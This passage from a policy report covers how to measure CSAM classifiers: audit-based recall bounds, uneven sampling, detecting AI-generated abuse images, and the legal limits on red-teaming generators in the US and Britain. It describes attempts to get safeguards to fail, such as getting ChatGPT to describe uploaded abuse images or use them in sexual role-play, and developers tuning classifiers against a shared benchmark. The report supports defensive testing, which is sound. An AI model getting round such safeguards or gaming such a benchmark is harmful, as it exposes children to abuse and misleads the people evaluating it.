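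A company can put a lower bound on a filter's recall by combining an audit with the number of violations the filter caught. Suppose a filter catches 95 violations per million images, and a clean audit of 30,000 images shows that it misses fewer than 100 per million. Recall is then at least 95 ÷ (95 + 100), or 49%. To show that recall is at least 95%, the company would need a clean sample of 600,000 images, which would show that the filter misses no more than 5 per million. But if the filter does miss 5 per million, a sample of that size will contain about three violations on average, so it probably won't be clean.

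An audit that finds a violation in its sample is still useful, but its result is weaker. With one violation in 30,000 images, the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, and with two it rises to about 1 in 4,800. Violations that reviewers miss also raise the limit. If reviewers notice only 80% of violations, a sample of 30,000 in which they find none supports a limit of 1 in 8,000.

A company can learn more from the same hours of review by sampling unevenly. Suppose that, of a million passed images, 10,000 were near misses that scored just below the threshold and 990,000 scored much lower. Reviewers check 2,000 of the near misses and find 8 violations, which implies about 40 in that group. They check 28,000 of the low scorers and find none, so that group contains at most 3 ÷ 28,000 × 990,000, or about 106. Lowering the threshold slightly would therefore catch about 40 more violations.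 An even sample of 30,000 images would have included only about 300 near misses, too few for a good estimate. The company still knows little about the most serious misses, which are violations that the classifier confidently gives a low score.

For the gravest harms, random audits can't replace a test on known violations. They are better suited to common harms and to noticing when a filter has broken. Each audit covers only one period, so a company has to repeat them as its users and their pictures change. In a chat service, a larger sample also means that strangers look at more private pictures.

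### Pictures made by AI

AI image generators have changed what child sexual abuse material (CSAM) looks like, and a classifier trained only on photographs may not recognise the images they produce. There is very little public evidence on how well classifiers detect these images. In April 2026, Tech Policy Press wrote that engineers typically couldn't say how much AI-generated CSAM the tools on sale miss.

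The best generators now produce pictures that look like photographs, so a classifier that has learned to recognise what is happening in a scene should recognise it in those pictures too. But the classifier may also have learned incidental features of real abuse images, such as poor lighting or the look of a cheap camera, which generated pictures can lack. Drawings and animations differ even more from photographs. SafetyKit's 90% is encouraging for drawings and animations, but OpenAI designed this classifier to detect AI-generated material, so the result doesn't carry over to older classifiers.

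OpenAI's card reports separate results for photographs and AI-generated images, which buyers need. The classifier also specifically signals when CSAM may be AI-generated. This could help investigators decide which cases may involve a child who is being abused now, but they would have to use it cautiously. Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) points out that some of this material is manipulated photographs of real children. If police gave every image marked as AI-generated the lowest priority, they would delay help for those children and for any child whose photograph the classifier had marked by mistake.

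Thorn says AI-generated material is still a small share of all CSAM, but it changes quickly, so test sets go out of date. According to a British government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385% on the year before, which implies it identified 13 in 2024. A test set built from the foundation's 2024 finds would have contained almost no videos of this kind. According to OpenAI's card, the company hasn't tested the classifier on video.

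AI-generated images also make it easier to miscount a classifier's results. If a generator produces 500 variations of one picture and the classifier catches them all, a test that counts every image records 500 successes, though the classifier has solved only one case. A better test would count groups of related images, or take one image from each group.

### Testing with images that are illegal to hold

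Possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in the United States. OpenAI pointed out in September 2025 that this makes it illegal to red-team a model (attack one's own system to find its weaknesses) with CSAM, even if the material is simulated. A company can test whether its image generator will draw a bomb by asking for one, but if it asks for an abuse image and the safeguards fail, the company has created an abuse image.

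OpenAI therefore wants legal protection for companies that do such work responsibly, and it supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, that would protect efforts to detect and reduce harmful AI-generated content. The argument for protection is strong, because a safeguard that nobody may test could fail for months before anyone notices. But the tests themselves produce abuse images, which could leak or resemble real children, and people with other motives could claim to be testing. Both concerns are reasons to license only a few testers and supervise them, which is roughly what Britain has chosen to do.

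In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (November 2025), the minister David Hanson explained why the law had to change. He wrote that companies were legally blocked from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, or faced significant legal risk if they ran such tests. Developers therefore couldn't verify that their safeguards worked.

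The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It lets the government make regulations creating a "technology testing defence" that would protect authorised people from prosecution for specified offences. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Parliament would have to approve the regulations, and during the debate a minister promised strict mandatory safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

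A company can rely on the Act to test only once regulations have created the defence and it has an authorisation under them. Under *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255* (2026), most of the Act takes effect only on dates that ministers set. Some parts started on 29 June 2026, but according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences*, a course for lawyers, many of the new offences still had no start date after that. A company that tested on the assumption that the new law already protected it could be committing a crime. According to McDowell, Runway tests its models before release only "to the extent legally permissible".

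Measuring a classifier is legally easier than attacking a generator, because the images already exist and nobody has to create any. The difficulty is getting access to them. OpenAI solved this through its partnership with NCMEC. Tech Policy Press proposes a more general arrangement, in which a trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation keeps a test set on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and get back scores for each type of content and each group of children, without ever seeing an image. Hospitals already share medical data for research in a similar way.

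A closed server would let OpenAI's classifier be compared with Thorn's and Google's on the same images, which no published figures currently allow. The operator would have to limit how often developers could submit, or they would keep adjusting their classifiers until their scores went up. The operator would also have to keep adding new images. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its card, ROOST has started its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and the Internet Watch Foundation offers in its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) to help audit AI models before and after launch.

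Testing the classifier alone would still miss part of what an input gate does. To find out how often users can get ChatGPT to describe an uploaded abuse image or work it into a sexual role-play, a tester would have to send real abuse images through the gate with the requests and record the model's replies. That would require either a closed server that could run the whole service or a legal defence covering such tests. The British government has mostly explained its defence in terms of what a model can generate, so whether it will also cover uploads depends on how ministers write the regulations.
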